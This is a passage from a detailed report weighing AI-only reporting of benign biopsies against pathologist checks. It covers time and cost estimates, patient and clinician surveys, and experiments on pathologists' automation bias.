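The share of time saved equals the share of biopsies removed only if normal and abnormal biopsies take equally long. If normal ones take a minute each, the saving is small, and a half-minute look at each one uses up more than 40% of it. The last row shows the saving if normal biopsies took longer than abnormal ones, as in the search for tuberculosis.

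In the main example, the 71 hours saved are just under two 40-hour weeks of one pathologist's time. The laboratory would issue one wrong report for about every 65 minutes saved. If about eight of the 65 patients came to harm, most of it minimal, one patient would be harmed for every nine hours saved. Pathologists would have missed some of these abnormalities too, so AI-only reporting would not be responsible for all of the harm.

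If each patient had three slides and the software had to clear all three, it might do so for only 17% of normal patients, and the saving would fall from 9.2% to less than 3%.

Large bowel biopsies are also only a tenth of a laboratory's samples, so if AI alone reported a fifth of them, pathologists would have about 2% fewer samples to report. If histopathology demand grows by 4.5% a year, new work would replace those samples in about five months. AI-only reporting would have to work for many other kinds of biopsy to make much difference to the shortage of pathologists.

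### What the software would cost

The laboratory has to run the software on all 10,000 biopsies to get 1,990 AI-only reports. If an hour of a pathologist's time is worth £100 (an invented figure), the 71 hours are worth about £7,100, or 71p for each biopsy processed. If the software cost more than that, the laboratory would lose money unless it also saved in other ways. It might still consider the software worthwhile if it could not recruit pathologists at any reasonable price.

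A licence or subscription is only part of the cost. The protocol for NICE's prostate appraisal also lists:

- connecting the software to laboratory systems and upgrading networks;
- training and supporting staff;
- processing fees, maintenance, updates and image storage;
- quality assurance, monitoring and cybersecurity.

AI-only reporting would probably need more monitoring than assisted reading, because pathologists would no longer notice the AI's errors during routine work. Any time they spent auditing biopsies the AI had cleared would reduce the time saved.

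A laboratory that still uses glass slides would also have to buy scanners, and its pathologists might read more slowly at first. The pathologists in da Silva and colleagues' study took a median of 98 seconds per slide with a microscope and 122 seconds on a screen. In the example, a 10% slowdown on the remaining biopsies would cancel out the whole saving. In *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Digital System for Histologic Classification* (2021), pathologists averaged 21.7 seconds per bowel polyp with a digital AI system and 13.0 seconds with a microscope, but with practice their time on the digital system fell from 28.9 seconds over the first 20 slides to about 16.5 over the last 20. Laboratories that already report from screens would not face this initial slowdown.

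False alarms, where the software flags a normal biopsy, also add work if they make someone look longer or order more tests. In da Silva and colleagues' study, pathologists sent more samples for staining and further review when they reconsidered their diagnoses with the software's output. The example has 1,575 false alarms. If each took one extra minute, together they would use up more than a third of the time saved.

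Published economic studies are of limited help. Most evaluations of AI in healthcare find it cost-effective or cost-saving, but they often leave out the costs of implementation and training, and favourable results are probably more likely to be published, according to *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology*, a 2026 review. The York Health Economics Consortium has examined the question for the NHS in *Can a Diagnostic AI Tool to Read Prostate Cancer Biopsies* (2025). Experts consulted for NICE's earlier review of Paige Prostate thought it difficult to say whether the pathologist time saved would outweigh the price. One expected staff to save time only after a learning curve.

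NICE's current appraisal should provide better figures for assisted reading. Its economists plan to estimate the cost of each additional quality-adjusted life year, a measure that combines length and quality of life. Their model sorts simulated patients by whether their diagnosis was correct, then follows the progress of any cancer over a lifetime. It therefore includes the later treatment and lost health that follow a missed cancer, which a calculation of reading time leaves out. Pathologists read digital images in both arms of the comparison, so the result will not show whether a laboratory should buy scanners to use AI.

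The appraisal was still at an early stage in summer 2026, with NICE inviting patient experts to come forward by 7 August. NICE is also assessing the cost-effectiveness of AI assistance for breast biopsies.

### Savings with a pathologist still reading every case

AI can also save time without replacing pathologists. In Eloy and colleagues' study, when pathologists reread the slides with Paige Prostate, the median time fell from 100.5 to 82 seconds for benign slides and from 253.5 to 206 seconds for cancers, a reduction of between 18% and 19% in each case. Diagnostic accuracy was similar, at 95.0% without AI and 93.8% with it.

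If assistance sped up the reading of bowel biopsies by the same proportion, the laboratory in the example would save about 142 hours, twice the saving from AI-only reports, and a pathologist would still sign every result. This may overstate the benefit of assistance, because the pathologists in Porto always read the slides with AI second, at least two weeks after first seeing them, and familiarity may explain some of the improvement. But even half the effect would match the saving from AI-only reports. A laboratory could also use both approaches, with the software reporting some biopsies alone and helping pathologists with the rest.

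Studies of other tissue have found similar time savings. In *Assessment of deep learning assistance for the pathological diagnosis of gastric cancer* (2022), 16 pathologists averaged 26.4 seconds per stomach slide without AI and 22.7 seconds with it. *AI for pathologists* (2026) reports a fall from 54.7 to 42.1 seconds for lymph node slides. The reduction was larger in *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases*, a hospital trial of AI for lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. Pathologists took 6 minutes 4 seconds without AI and 3 minutes 41 seconds with it, even though there were more slides to read in the AI group. However, that result comes from only 27 timings of two pathologists, and 23 of those were of the same pathologist.

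AI assistance can also reduce extra tests and second opinions. In Porto, pathologists requested immunohistochemistry in 46% of readings without AI and 36% with it, and second opinions in 12% without AI and 7% with it. For benign slides alone, requests for staining fell by 17%. Articulate Pro found a larger fall in everyday practice. At a 1% threshold, the program that Blilie and colleagues tested could have avoided 44%, 42% and 21% of the stains at their three laboratories. A pathologist would still have examined the original slide before skipping a stain.

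Using fewer stains reduces waiting and costs, but it does not necessarily save the pathologist's time. In *AI for pathologists*, pathologists read lymph nodes fastest when they had the extra stain, averaging 26.2 seconds.

Software can also save work by sending each case to the right pathologist. *Artificial intelligence-based triaging of cutaneous melanocytic lesions* (Lucassen, Stathonikos and colleagues, 2024) simulated a department in which one specialist and four general pathologists shared 500 samples of moles, melanomas and related skin growths. With random allocation, each general pathologist received an average of 13 complex cases and would have had to pass them on to the specialist. When the software sent the cases that looked most complex straight to the specialist, each general pathologist received two complex cases.

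This avoided about 44 duplicate readings per 500 cases, or roughly 9%, and a pathologist still examined every sample. The comparison with random allocation probably exaggerates the benefit because, as Lucassen and colleagues note, a laboratory can allocate cases more sensibly by using information such as where the doctor took the sample. However, a software mistake would do much less harm here than in AI-only reporting, since a complex case sent to a general pathologist could still reach the specialist.

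Triage can also help urgent patients without reducing how much pathologists read, as it did at Musgrove Park Hospital. If the main aim is to shorten the wait for a cancer diagnosis, reordering the queue partly achieves this while pathologists still check every report.

### Pathologists who see fewer normal biopsies

AI-only reporting would also change the mix of biopsies that pathologists read. In the bowel example, the share of normal biopsies would fall from 35% to about 20% (1,575 of 8,010). The change would be greater for the Brazilian prostate samples, where about 70% of all samples were benign but only 27 of the 200 that the software flagged (13.5%) were. Fifteen of those 27 showed atrophy, which can look like cancer. A pathologist who read only the flagged samples would see few benign ones, and many of those would be unusual.

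Jia and colleagues share the worry, relayed by the Royal College of Pathologists, that trainees would lose the straightforward cases they learn from. Trainees might then mistake ordinary variation for disease. Experienced pathologists might also start to overestimate how common disease is and diagnose it too readily. With prostate biopsies, more men could then have repeat biopsies or years of monitoring for something harmless.

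These effects are plausible, but so far they are only predictions. One of the experts NICE consulted thought AI assistance could lead pathologists to report ASAP more often, because the software flags more suspicious areas, or less often, because they feel surer of their diagnoses. In Porto, reports of ASAP fell from 34 to 23 of the 420 readings when pathologists used AI. But those pathologists still read all the benign slides, so the result is little guide to what would happen if they no longer read most of them.

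A laboratory with digital slides could easily give trainees a collection of normal ones. This would help them learn what healthy tissue looks like, but not how often disease occurs among patients. To learn that, they would need to keep reading some unselected cases, including ones the software had already cleared. Experienced pathologists might need to do the same, which would use up some of the time that AI-only reporting was meant to save.

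## What patients and clinicians say about unchecked benign results

Surveys about AI in medicine usually ask whether people would accept software that helps a doctor. Few ask about results that no doctor has checked, and only one seems to have asked patients about unchecked benign biopsy results. That survey, *Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance* (Browning, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), reports the answers of 130 patients and nine clinicians in Britain. Several of the researchers also worked on Articulate Pro.

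### The question put to 130 men

Browning and colleagues approached 32 prostate cancer support groups, and 12 in England and Wales agreed to email an anonymous online survey to their members. The survey opened in February 2024, ran for six weeks and received 130 replies, three of them from people answering for a patient. Five groups reported a total of 1,092 members and the other seven gave no figure, so fewer than 12% of members replied. All respondents first read a short explanation of what pathologists do with prostate biopsies and how AI might help them.

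Two survey statements dealt with a benign result. Both began "I would feel comfortable with an AI diagnosis that my biopsy was benign". One continued "but would want a pathologist to double check if this result was accurate". The other continued "without a pathologist checking that this result was accurate", followed by the condition "if the pathologist was confident in the AI output".

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Neutral or did not know | Disagreed |
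|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable with AI assistance if a pathologist is responsible for the final report | 122 of 130 (94%) | 5 | 3 |
| Comfortable with an AI benign result, but would want a pathologist to double-check it | 120 of 129 (93%) | 4 | 5 |
| Comfortable with AI replacing a second pathologist's opinion | 61 of 129 (47%) | 30 | 38 |
| Comfortable with an AI benign result that no pathologist checks | 30 of 130 (23%) | 19 | 81 |
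| Would prefer humans to do every step without AI | 12 of 129 (9%) | 26 | 91 |

Without the check, agreement fell from 93% to 23% (95% confidence interval 16% to 31%). Of the 81 men who disagreed, 34 disagreed strongly. Very few of the men opposed AI itself. About 85% expected it to make prostate cancer diagnosis more accurate and 76% expected it to shorten the wait, so most of those who rejected an unchecked result must have expected some benefit from AI.

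The answers about a second opinion fall in between. Nearly half the men were comfortable with one pathologist reading the biopsy and the software replacing a second. Many of them apparently wanted at least one person to look at the slide but did not insist on two.

The first benign statement combines comfort with the AI result and a wish for a pathologist to check it, so a man could have agreed mainly because of one or the other. Since 120 men agreed with this statement and 30 agreed that they would be comfortable with an unchecked result, at least 20 must have agreed with both. Perhaps these men would prefer a check but would be comfortable without one. At most ten men accepted an unchecked result without also asking for a check.

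The second statement also requires the pathologist to be "confident in the AI output", which could mean trusting the program in general or trusting this particular man's result. The latter would be difficult without looking at something from his case. With an AI-only report, no pathologist would have an opinion about the individual biopsy. If the statement had made that plain, even fewer men might have agreed.

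Thirty-six men added comments about AI. Most were optimistic, but 11 asked for human oversight or quality control and seven worried about mistakes. One feared that AI would let a health service "dumb down the level of people dealing with biopsies". Another suggested something close to AI-only reporting. He thought a computer could return clear positive and negative results instantly, and that only unclear ones might need a pathologist.

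### Information that might change their minds

About half the men (66 of 130) wanted more information about AI-assisted diagnosis. Another 57 would be comfortable without more information as long as the AI had clinical approval, and only five would refuse AI regardless of what they were told. The men cared more about how developers had tested the software and how it compared with a pathologist than about how it worked or was developed. The item they most often rated important was who had ultimate responsibility for the diagnosis (105 of 128, or 82%).

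These questions were about AI that assists a pathologist, so they are not evidence that the 81 men who rejected an unchecked result would be persuaded by information. Some might become more opposed, because a man who wants to know who is responsible would learn that nobody had looked at his slide.

A recommendation from pathologists might help more, since 103 of 128 men thought pathologists should decide whether AI was appropriate. But the statement about unchecked results already assumed that the pathologist was confident, and 62% of the men still disagreed with it. The men seem willing to let pathologists decide whether to use AI, but still want them to check the results.

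### Nine clinicians

In May 2024, Browning and colleagues invited 29 clinicians who manage prostate patients at one large teaching hospital to take a similar survey. The group included urologists, oncologists, radiologists and specialist nurses, but no pathologists. These clinicians would receive an AI-only report and explain it to the patient. Nine replied. The survey did not ask for their roles because, in such a small group, the answers could have identified them.

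All nine clinicians were comfortable with AI assistance when a pathologist remained responsible, and five of the nine (56%) were comfortable with an unchecked benign result. Even if the nine were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for that 56% would run from about 21% to 86%. The result therefore cannot establish whether most clinicians support unchecked reports, or whether urologists feel differently from nurses. It is also weak evidence that clinicians are more willing than patients, although 56% is more than twice the 23% among patients.

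The nine clinicians may also be unusual because of where they work. Their hospital's pathologists have reported entirely from digital slides since 2020 and have tested prostate AI themselves. One clinician wrote of being confident in the AI if the pathologists were, "given that we know and trust the pathologists". A urologist whose hospital sends its biopsies to an outside company might not share that confidence. None of the nine had personal experience of diagnostic AI, and three said they would find it difficult to trust AI to make a diagnosis.

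About 85% of the patients thought AI would make doctors more confident in a biopsy report, but only two of the nine clinicians agreed. The numbers are again tiny, but patients may be overestimating their doctors' enthusiasm for AI.

### Who answered and what they did not know

The patients were all men over 45, and 86% were over 65. They belonged to a support group and chose to answer a survey about AI. People who volunteer for such a survey may like technology more than most patients do, in which case 23% would be too high. The confidence interval doesn't account for this because it covers only random sampling error.

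Browning and colleagues think most of the men had probably had a cancer diagnosis. This is an important limitation because an AI-only benign report would mostly go to men who do not have cancer. A man who has lived with cancer knows how a missed cancer could have harmed him, and some of these men may have had a benign result before the biopsy that found their disease. Men whose biopsies really were benign might worry less about how the laboratory reached that result, or they might worry more because nobody would be planning to look again soon.

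The question was hypothetical, and the survey gave no figures for how often the software or a pathologist would miss a cancer. It also offered no benefit for giving up the check, such as a faster result. People are likely to want a check that seems to have no downside, even if in practice it delays other patients' results. The 23% therefore measures how many men like the idea of an unchecked result when they have no particular reason to accept one, and a hospital cannot use it to determine how many would refuse.

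### Other surveys of patients and the public

An earlier British survey by an overlapping group of researchers seems much more favourable, but its question was easier to agree with. In *The Use of Digital Pathology and Artificial Intelligence in Histopathological Diagnostic Assessment*, Rakovic, Colling and colleagues (2022) analysed answers from 1,276 supporters of the charity Prostate Cancer UK who had had a prostate biopsy. Of these, 83% were positive about AI, 16% were unsure and 1% were against it. The question described a program that could help "by double checking results", and asked for opinions on research into whether it could assist pathologists. Rakovic and colleagues, one of whom worked for Paige, acknowledge that some of their questions may have sounded favourable to the technology.

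The comments in that survey suggest that the men would have been less keen on AI-only reports. Eighteen of those who were unsure wanted human input or a human double-check. One respondent wrote that a system without human confirmation would have to produce "zero false negatives", a standard that neither software nor pathologists meet. Another mentioned the Post Office scandal, in which British courts convicted branch managers on evidence from faulty accounting software.

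The best evidence on the wider public comes from Lewis, Groarke and colleagues (2025), in *Public Awareness of and Attitudes Toward the Use of AI in Pathology*. They surveyed 1,518 British adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. Sixty per cent did not support a cancer diagnosis "being made or ruled out by AI only", close to the 62% of Browning and colleagues' patients who disagreed with an unchecked benign result. Ninety-seven per cent supported a pathologist making the diagnosis with AI assistance.

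The close match suggests that the support-group members were not unusually cautious. But the statement covered positive diagnoses as well as negative ones, and some people might accept an AI-only report of a benign biopsy but not of a cancer. The survey's date also matters, because people who were more aware of AI in pathology were more supportive of using it in cancer diagnosis. Lewis and colleagues ran the survey on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, and only 23% of respondents were somewhat or moderately aware that anyone was developing AI for pathology. Men were also more supportive than women, so an all-male sample like Browning and colleagues' may overstate women's support for unchecked results.

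Patients in Munich were even less keen on AI working alone. Browning and colleagues describe a study there by Rodler and colleagues of patients having prostate surgery or tests for suspected cancer. Their trust in AI was generally high, but low when no physician checked the results. *Patient perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer diagnosis* (Fransen, Kwee and colleagues, 2024) reports that in what appears to be the same study, 67% preferred AI-assisted diagnosis and 1% preferred AI alone. The difference between 1% and 23% probably has a lot to do with the question asked, because someone who would tolerate an unchecked result will still choose a checked one if both are on offer.

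*Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, a scoping review, also found that most patients in the nine studies it compared wanted doctors to use AI as support. The generally positive figures in large surveys are consistent with this preference. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, for example, 62% of about 12,650 patients were positive about hospitals that use AI, but the question was about AI that assists in diagnosis.

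### Why patients want a doctor involved

Interviews and focus groups help to explain these answers. In *Men's sociotechnical imaginaries of artificial intelligence for prostate cancer diagnostics*, Lysø, Hesjedal and colleagues (2024) held ten focus groups with 48 Norwegian men aged 54 to 85 to discuss AI for reading MRI scans. Unlike most researchers, they included men who had been tested for prostate cancer but not diagnosed, and men who had never been tested. The men expected AI to find cancer earlier and more precisely, but also to damage communication between patients and professionals.

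According to Browning and colleagues' summary, these men trusted the health service and its doctors, who they believed would use only well-tested tools. *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* (Berger, Håland and Solbjør, 2025) found a similar basic trust in the health service among 18 men whose own diagnosis had involved AI.

This kind of trust could help patients accept AI-only reports. They rarely meet the pathologist and mostly take the laboratory's methods on faith, so if their urologist is happy with an AI-only result, they may be too. But the trust depends partly on believing that professionals are paying attention. If a patient's cancer was missed and he then found out that no pathologist had looked at his biopsy, he might lose confidence in the health service as well as in the software.

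Attitudes also vary between countries. *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use* reports that Swedish women strongly supported both fully and partly autonomous reading of mammograms, whereas studies in Britain, the Netherlands and Italy found less support for AI working independently. *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* reports that British women of screening age liked triage least and were more willing to let AI assist the two readers or replace one of them. In some versions of triage, as in AI-only reporting of benign biopsies, the software selects which images no human will see.

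### When people know how accurate the AI is

Some researchers have told people how well the AI performs, or asked them to suppose that it is better than a doctor. This usually makes people more willing to accept AI without a doctor, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the wording.

Fransen and colleagues gave questionnaires to 212 men who were about to have a prostate MRI, 83% of whom had no history of prostate cancer. These men are more like those who would receive AI-only benign reports than the support-group members are. Fransen and colleagues told them to imagine that AI and radiologists performed about equally well. Only 15% would accept a diagnosis without a radiologist when the program was highly certain. This makes it less likely that Browning and colleagues' figure was so low only because their respondents had already had cancer.

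When Fransen and colleagues asked the same men about a program that outperformed radiologists, 52% said they would accept it and about a third were neutral. That is a big increase for one change in the question. However, the men could have agreed because they preferred the better reader, without considering whether anyone would check its work. The question was also about diagnosis from MRI, whereas a biopsy is usually the test that settles whether a man has cancer.

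Patients at a breast clinic were less willing to accept AI working alone. *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence* describes a survey of 1,534 people who attended the clinic's imaging department between July and October 2024. Of these, 66.9% disagreed with AI being the only reader of their mammogram, and 66.1% preferred a radiologist to review it even if AI proved more accurate. The clinic was for people with symptoms, so a missed cancer may have seemed a more immediate danger to them than to people having a routine test.

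In *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness*, Chai, Abraham and colleagues (2026) asked 110 men with prostate cancer directly about biopsy software. The men were on active surveillance (regular tests instead of immediate treatment). Their median trust rating was 8 out of 10 for pathologists and 7 for trained biopsy AI. Despite this small gap, 48% were concerned about a lack of human oversight. When asked what would increase their trust, 55% chose proof that AI was more accurate than doctors, but only 32% chose proof that it was equally accurate. Most of the men were recruited through a newsletter with an estimated response rate of 5.5%, so they were probably more engaged than typical patients.

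If patients generally think this way, the Articulate Pro results are a problem, because a leaflet could not honestly have told them that the AI was better than a pathologist.

### Trading the check for speed or accuracy

A choice experiment can show what people would want in return for giving up a human check. Respondents choose between two hypothetical services that differ in several ways, and researchers work out how much each feature influenced the choices. Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025) ran one with 802 Australians eligible for breast screening, reported in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*. The services differed in the role of AI, its accuracy, who owned it, whose scans it was trained on, privacy, and the wait for results.

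In one option, specialists looked only at the mammograms that the AI did not consider very low risk. This is very similar to AI-only reporting of benign biopsies.

The analysis gives each feature a weight, and the weights add up to a score for the whole service. If *d* is the score of one service minus the score of the other, the expected share of people choosing the first is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)). Equal scores give a share of 50%. The table compares three roles for AI with a service in which two specialists read every mammogram while seeing the AI's results. The last column is calculated from the published weights.

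| Role of AI | Weight | How much faster results would have to be | Share choosing it, other things equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist and AI | −0.300 | 10 days | 43% |
| Triage, with no specialist for very low-risk scans | −0.628 | 21 days | 35% |
| AI only | −1.153 | about 38 days | 24% |

Each day of waiting had a weight of −0.030, so results would have to arrive about 21 days sooner (0.628 divided by 0.030) to make up for triage for the average respondent. Australian women wait only about two weeks for their results, so even an instant result would not be enough. The same would apply to prostate patients at the Articulate Pro hospitals, where reports took less than two weeks on average even without AI.

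Accuracy could make up more of the difference. Pearce and colleagues described it as the percentage of radiologists that the AI outperformed, and each percentage point was worth 0.022. Improving the AI from better than 75% of radiologists to better than all of them would add 0.55, which is not quite enough to offset triage by itself. If results also arrived a week sooner, the total would be 0.76, and triage with the better AI would win slightly more than half the choices against two specialists with the weaker AI.

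These averages combine people with very different views. Accuracy mattered most to 40% of the respondents, who had no statistically significant objection to triage or even to AI alone. Another 42% were strongly against AI, and the remaining 18% were concerned about it. If a hospital introduced AI-only reports, many patients might hardly care, while many others might object regardless of the figures. The hospital could let patients ask for a pathologist, although every request would reduce the time saved.

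Pearce and colleagues estimated that using AI in ways the public dislikes could cut screening participation by up to 22%. The effect on biopsy uptake would probably be smaller, because a man with a suspicious scan has a stronger reason to be tested than a healthy woman invited for screening.

In the largest of these experiments, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026, *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*) asked 3,000 American adults to choose between pairs of clinic visits in which AI diagnosed a rash from a photograph. People were 18 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present, and 33 points more likely if the AI was better than a specialist. Accuracy seems to have mattered much more to them than a clinician's presence.

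However, the 33-point gain for an AI better than a specialist is measured against an AI worse than a general practitioner, which no hospital should be considering. An AI as good as a specialist added 25 points, so exceeding specialist level added only about 8 more. By these averages, most people would prefer a specialist-level AI with a clinician present to a superior AI without one.

Certification might narrow the gap. Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) added 11 points, as did certification by the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Together they would outweigh the clinician's 18 points if the effects add up. A clinician can also answer questions and reassure patients, which a pathologist checking a slide does not do, so the experiment may overstate how much people would value the pathologist's check. But missing a cancer is much more serious than mistaking scabies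 for dry skin, so people could want a check more for biopsies.

None of these experiments gave people awaiting a biopsy result a realistic choice. Researchers could ask them to choose between a benign report from software in two days and one from a pathologist in ten days, and tell them how often each would miss a cancer. Their answers would be much more useful to a hospital than another survey of whether people feel comfortable with AI.

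Two other sources of patients' views will probably not show whether patients would accept unchecked benign results. The NHS trial of Galen Breast collected feedback from patients, including on the ethics of using AI in diagnosis, but in April 2026 Bailey wrote that the researchers were still analysing it. A pathologist read every biopsy in that trial, so the patients had no experience of unchecked results. Researchers in Belgium, Italy and Spain are planning a survey called *Acceptability of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis of prostate cancer*, but it will recruit people with localised prostate cancer, so it will again leave out men whose biopsies were benign.

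### Pathologists on giving up the signature

Nobody seems to have published a survey on whether pathologists would let software issue benign reports. Existing surveys are mostly about AI in general or about jobs. In *Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence Within Dermatopathology*, an older survey of people who diagnose skin biopsies, 72% of 718 respondents thought AI would improve their field, but only 6% expected it to replace human pathologists in the foreseeable future. Most had never used AI for diagnosis. We can also infer little from their answers about their views on AI-only reporting, since software could report some biopsies without replacing anyone.

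All eight pathologists who answered the final survey in Articulate Pro felt confident using the AI software, but they were still signing every report. Their confidence therefore doesn't show that they would support AI-only reports.

Some pathologists object to AI-only reporting on principle. *Artificial intelligence in pathology*, a 2026 paper on introducing AI without exhausting its users, argues that pathologists bear ultimate responsibility for diagnostic reports and cannot delegate it to AI. It recommends software that marks suspicious spots, because these are quicker and easier for a pathologist to check than a probability alone. That works for suspected cancers, but a benign biopsy has no suspicious spot to mark, so the pathologist would still have to look at the whole slide.

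In *Can Technology Make Pathology More Human?*, Bristow (2026) asked a panel of four where automation should stop. David West, who runs the pathology software company Proscia, said there was no single stopping point and that software would take on more tasks as trust grew. But he expected pathologists to keep signing reports and accepting legal responsibility for them. He thought software that could handle the complex problems pathologists face every day was probably "decades rather than years" away. He did not suggest AI-only reports of simple benign biopsies, though his estimate does not rule them out much sooner.

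Syed Hoda, a professor of pathology at NYU Langone Health in New York, thought the profession should decide which tasks to delegate and when the evidence was good enough. His department does not use AI for routine diagnosis because it has not seen enough evidence that the available tools work reliably on its scanners and patients. Since it does not yet use AI even with a pathologist checking the results, it is unlikely to let AI report biopsies alone.

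Derek Welch, chief medical officer of the American laboratory company PathGroup, was more optimistic about the pace of change. He said pathologists would trust AI if they saw good data on its sensitivity, predictive values and misleading outputs, as they would with a new chemistry analyser. David Gibbs, who directs an NHS pathology network in south-west England, complained that hospitals keep repeating one another's validation studies, and wanted a national collection of results they could all use. His network does not routinely use AI for diagnosis, but some of the outside companies that report its excess cases are developing their own tools, mainly for measurement and quality control, so AI can enter a hospital's reporting without the hospital choosing it.

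Four people cannot represent the profession, and Bristow did not ask them specifically about benign biopsies. Other pathologists, including David Snead of the COBIx team, are more favourable, though Snead has a financial interest in the program. Bailey expects autonomous AI to become usable before long, and wrote that Getting It Right First Time, an NHS improvement programme, was about to look into its use in pathology.

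## What a pathologist's check adds and what sampling could replace

Most men in the British prostate survey wanted a pathologist to check a benign result from AI. A check protects a patient only when the pathologist catches an error made by the software. How often that happens depends on how the pathologist does the check and on whether pathologists tend to misread the same biopsies as the software.

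### Three kinds of check

In an independent read, the pathologist reaches a diagnosis before seeing the AI output, as in the second-read phase of Articulate Pro. This prevents the output from influencing the diagnosis, but the read takes as long as an ordinary one, and someone has to settle any disagreements with the AI. Browning and colleagues report sending 142 of 386 cases (37%) for adjudication, including cases where the disagreement was over cancer grade.

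An assisted read is a concurrent read, which can be faster but brings a risk of automation bias.

A pathologist doing a quick confirmation already knows that the software has called the biopsy benign and looks at it for perhaps half a minute. In the bowel example, this would keep about three quarters of the time that AI-only reporting saves. Nobody seems to have tested how often such a check would catch disease the software missed, so the evidence has to come from assisted reads and from an older practice in cervical screening.

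### When the AI output is wrong

*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to checking a benign result. Eight French pathologists read 115 larynx biopsies twice, once with AI and once without, at least two weeks apart. The biopsies ranged from benign tissue through low-grade and high-grade dysplasia to invasive cancer. When reading with AI, the pathologists saw the program's diagnosis, its confidence score and a map of the areas it based the diagnosis on.

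Overall, the pathologists missed cancer less often with AI, in 35 of 312 readings compared with about 54 without it. However, the program missed six of the 39 cancers. When the pathologists read those six slides with AI, they caught the cancer in about 60% of readings and missed it in 19 of 48. In five of those 19, the same pathologist had recognised the cancer without AI.

One specialist's error was to accept the program's answer of high-grade dysplasia, which is less harmful than missing the disease altogether. Two less experienced pathologists made more serious errors by accepting answers of low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue.

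The program had low confidence in all six wrong answers, and the less experienced pathologists seem to have ignored the warning. Under AI-only reporting, slides like these would go to a pathologist anyway. Laboratories should therefore be careful about showing pathologists the program's prediction for the slides it refers. Jia and colleagues suggest that pathologists review uncertain cases and see the prediction only if they ask for it.

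Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, ran a larger trial with a less encouraging result. Eight pathologists read 658 lung cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. AI raised their accuracy from 83.2% to 91.7%. But the AI was wrong on 15 cases, and the pathologists' final diagnosis matched its wrong output in 93 of the 120 assisted readings of those cases (77.5%).

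In 81 of the 93 readings, the same pathologist had also been wrong without AI, so automation bias is a weaker explanation than it first appears. The published counts imply that the pathologists were right in 34 of the 120 readings (28%) without AI and in 26 (22%) with it. Most of the cases the program got wrong were therefore difficult for pathologists too. An independent read would have caught little more than a quarter of the program's errors, although the same pathologists were right in 83% of all their unaided readings.

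The program's errors still did some harm. When it was wrong, the pathologists abandoned 12 of their 34 correct answers (35%). When it was right, they switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in only 20 of about 4,350 readings. People probably change their minds more often on difficult cases, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The trial is only a rough guide to benign biopsies. Only two of the 15 cases were about whether tissue was benign or malignant, and the others were about the type or origin of a cancer. All 15 were among the third of cases in which the program was least confident. AI-only reporting would refer many such cases to a pathologist, and the remaining errors would be biopsies that the software called benign with high confidence. Neither experiment shows how well pathologists catch such errors.

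An older experiment, *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* (2020), found a steeper drop in accuracy. Pathologists correctly classified about 76% of the more difficult liver cancers without AI, but only 31% when the AI output was wrong. These figures exaggerate the effect of wrong output if the cancers the AI got wrong were harder than the rest, as they were in Guo and colleagues' trial.

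Researchers can avoid this problem by planting wrong answers on cases they choose. The clearest example is a radiology experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. No laboratory would use software that was wrong so often, but the experiment shows that people can follow bad advice on images they would otherwise have read correctly.

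Experience seems to help in pathology too. Cai, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment-Friendly Foundational Framework for Efficient Computational Pathology*, asked four pathologists whether 120 lung cancers had started in the lung or spread there. With AI, the pathologists corrected 67 wrong answers and changed 21 right ones to wrong. The two junior pathologists made 17 of those 21 changes.

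### Checking against the clock

A quick confirmation adds time pressure, which Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first without AI and then, two weeks later, with it. For half the images, the participants had a ten-second countdown.

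In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), someone abandoned a correct judgement after seeing a wrong AI output. A judgement counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it is not comparable with the 77.5% in the lung trial. The equivalent figure for the lung trial is 0.2%, partly because its program made far fewer errors.

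These reversals occurred in 19 of 280 estimates with or without the countdown. With the countdown, their average error rose from 19 to 28 percentage points, and participants gave the AI output more weight. Hurrying could have a larger effect on benign biopsies, because the pathologist is searching a slide for a small cancer rather than estimating a percentage, and a hurried reader may never look at the right spot.

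### The case for a quick look

These results support the argument that a hurried check gives reassurance without much protection. The pathologist would know the expected answer, have little time, and almost always find the software was right. In the bowel example, only 65 of the 1,990 cleared biopsies were abnormal. David Gibbs, the NHS network director on Bristow's panel, pointed out that pathologists who mostly see benign biopsies come to expect them, which may make subtle abnormalities easier to overlook. He also thought today's scepticism about AI could turn into overconfidence as workloads grow.

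A pathologist's signature after a half-minute check could also mislead the patient and the clinician into thinking that the pathologist had read the slide properly. The pathologist might be liable for missing a disease that nobody could reliably find in that time.

Some of the errors AI makes are obvious to a pathologist at a glance. Most of the cancers that Paige Prostate missed at Yale were on faulty scans, and a pathologist would notice a badly blurred image. The three aggressive cancers that Blilie and colleagues' program missed were also easy to recognise. A pathologist might also see that the tissue came from the wrong organ, or read on the request form that the patient had had a transplant.

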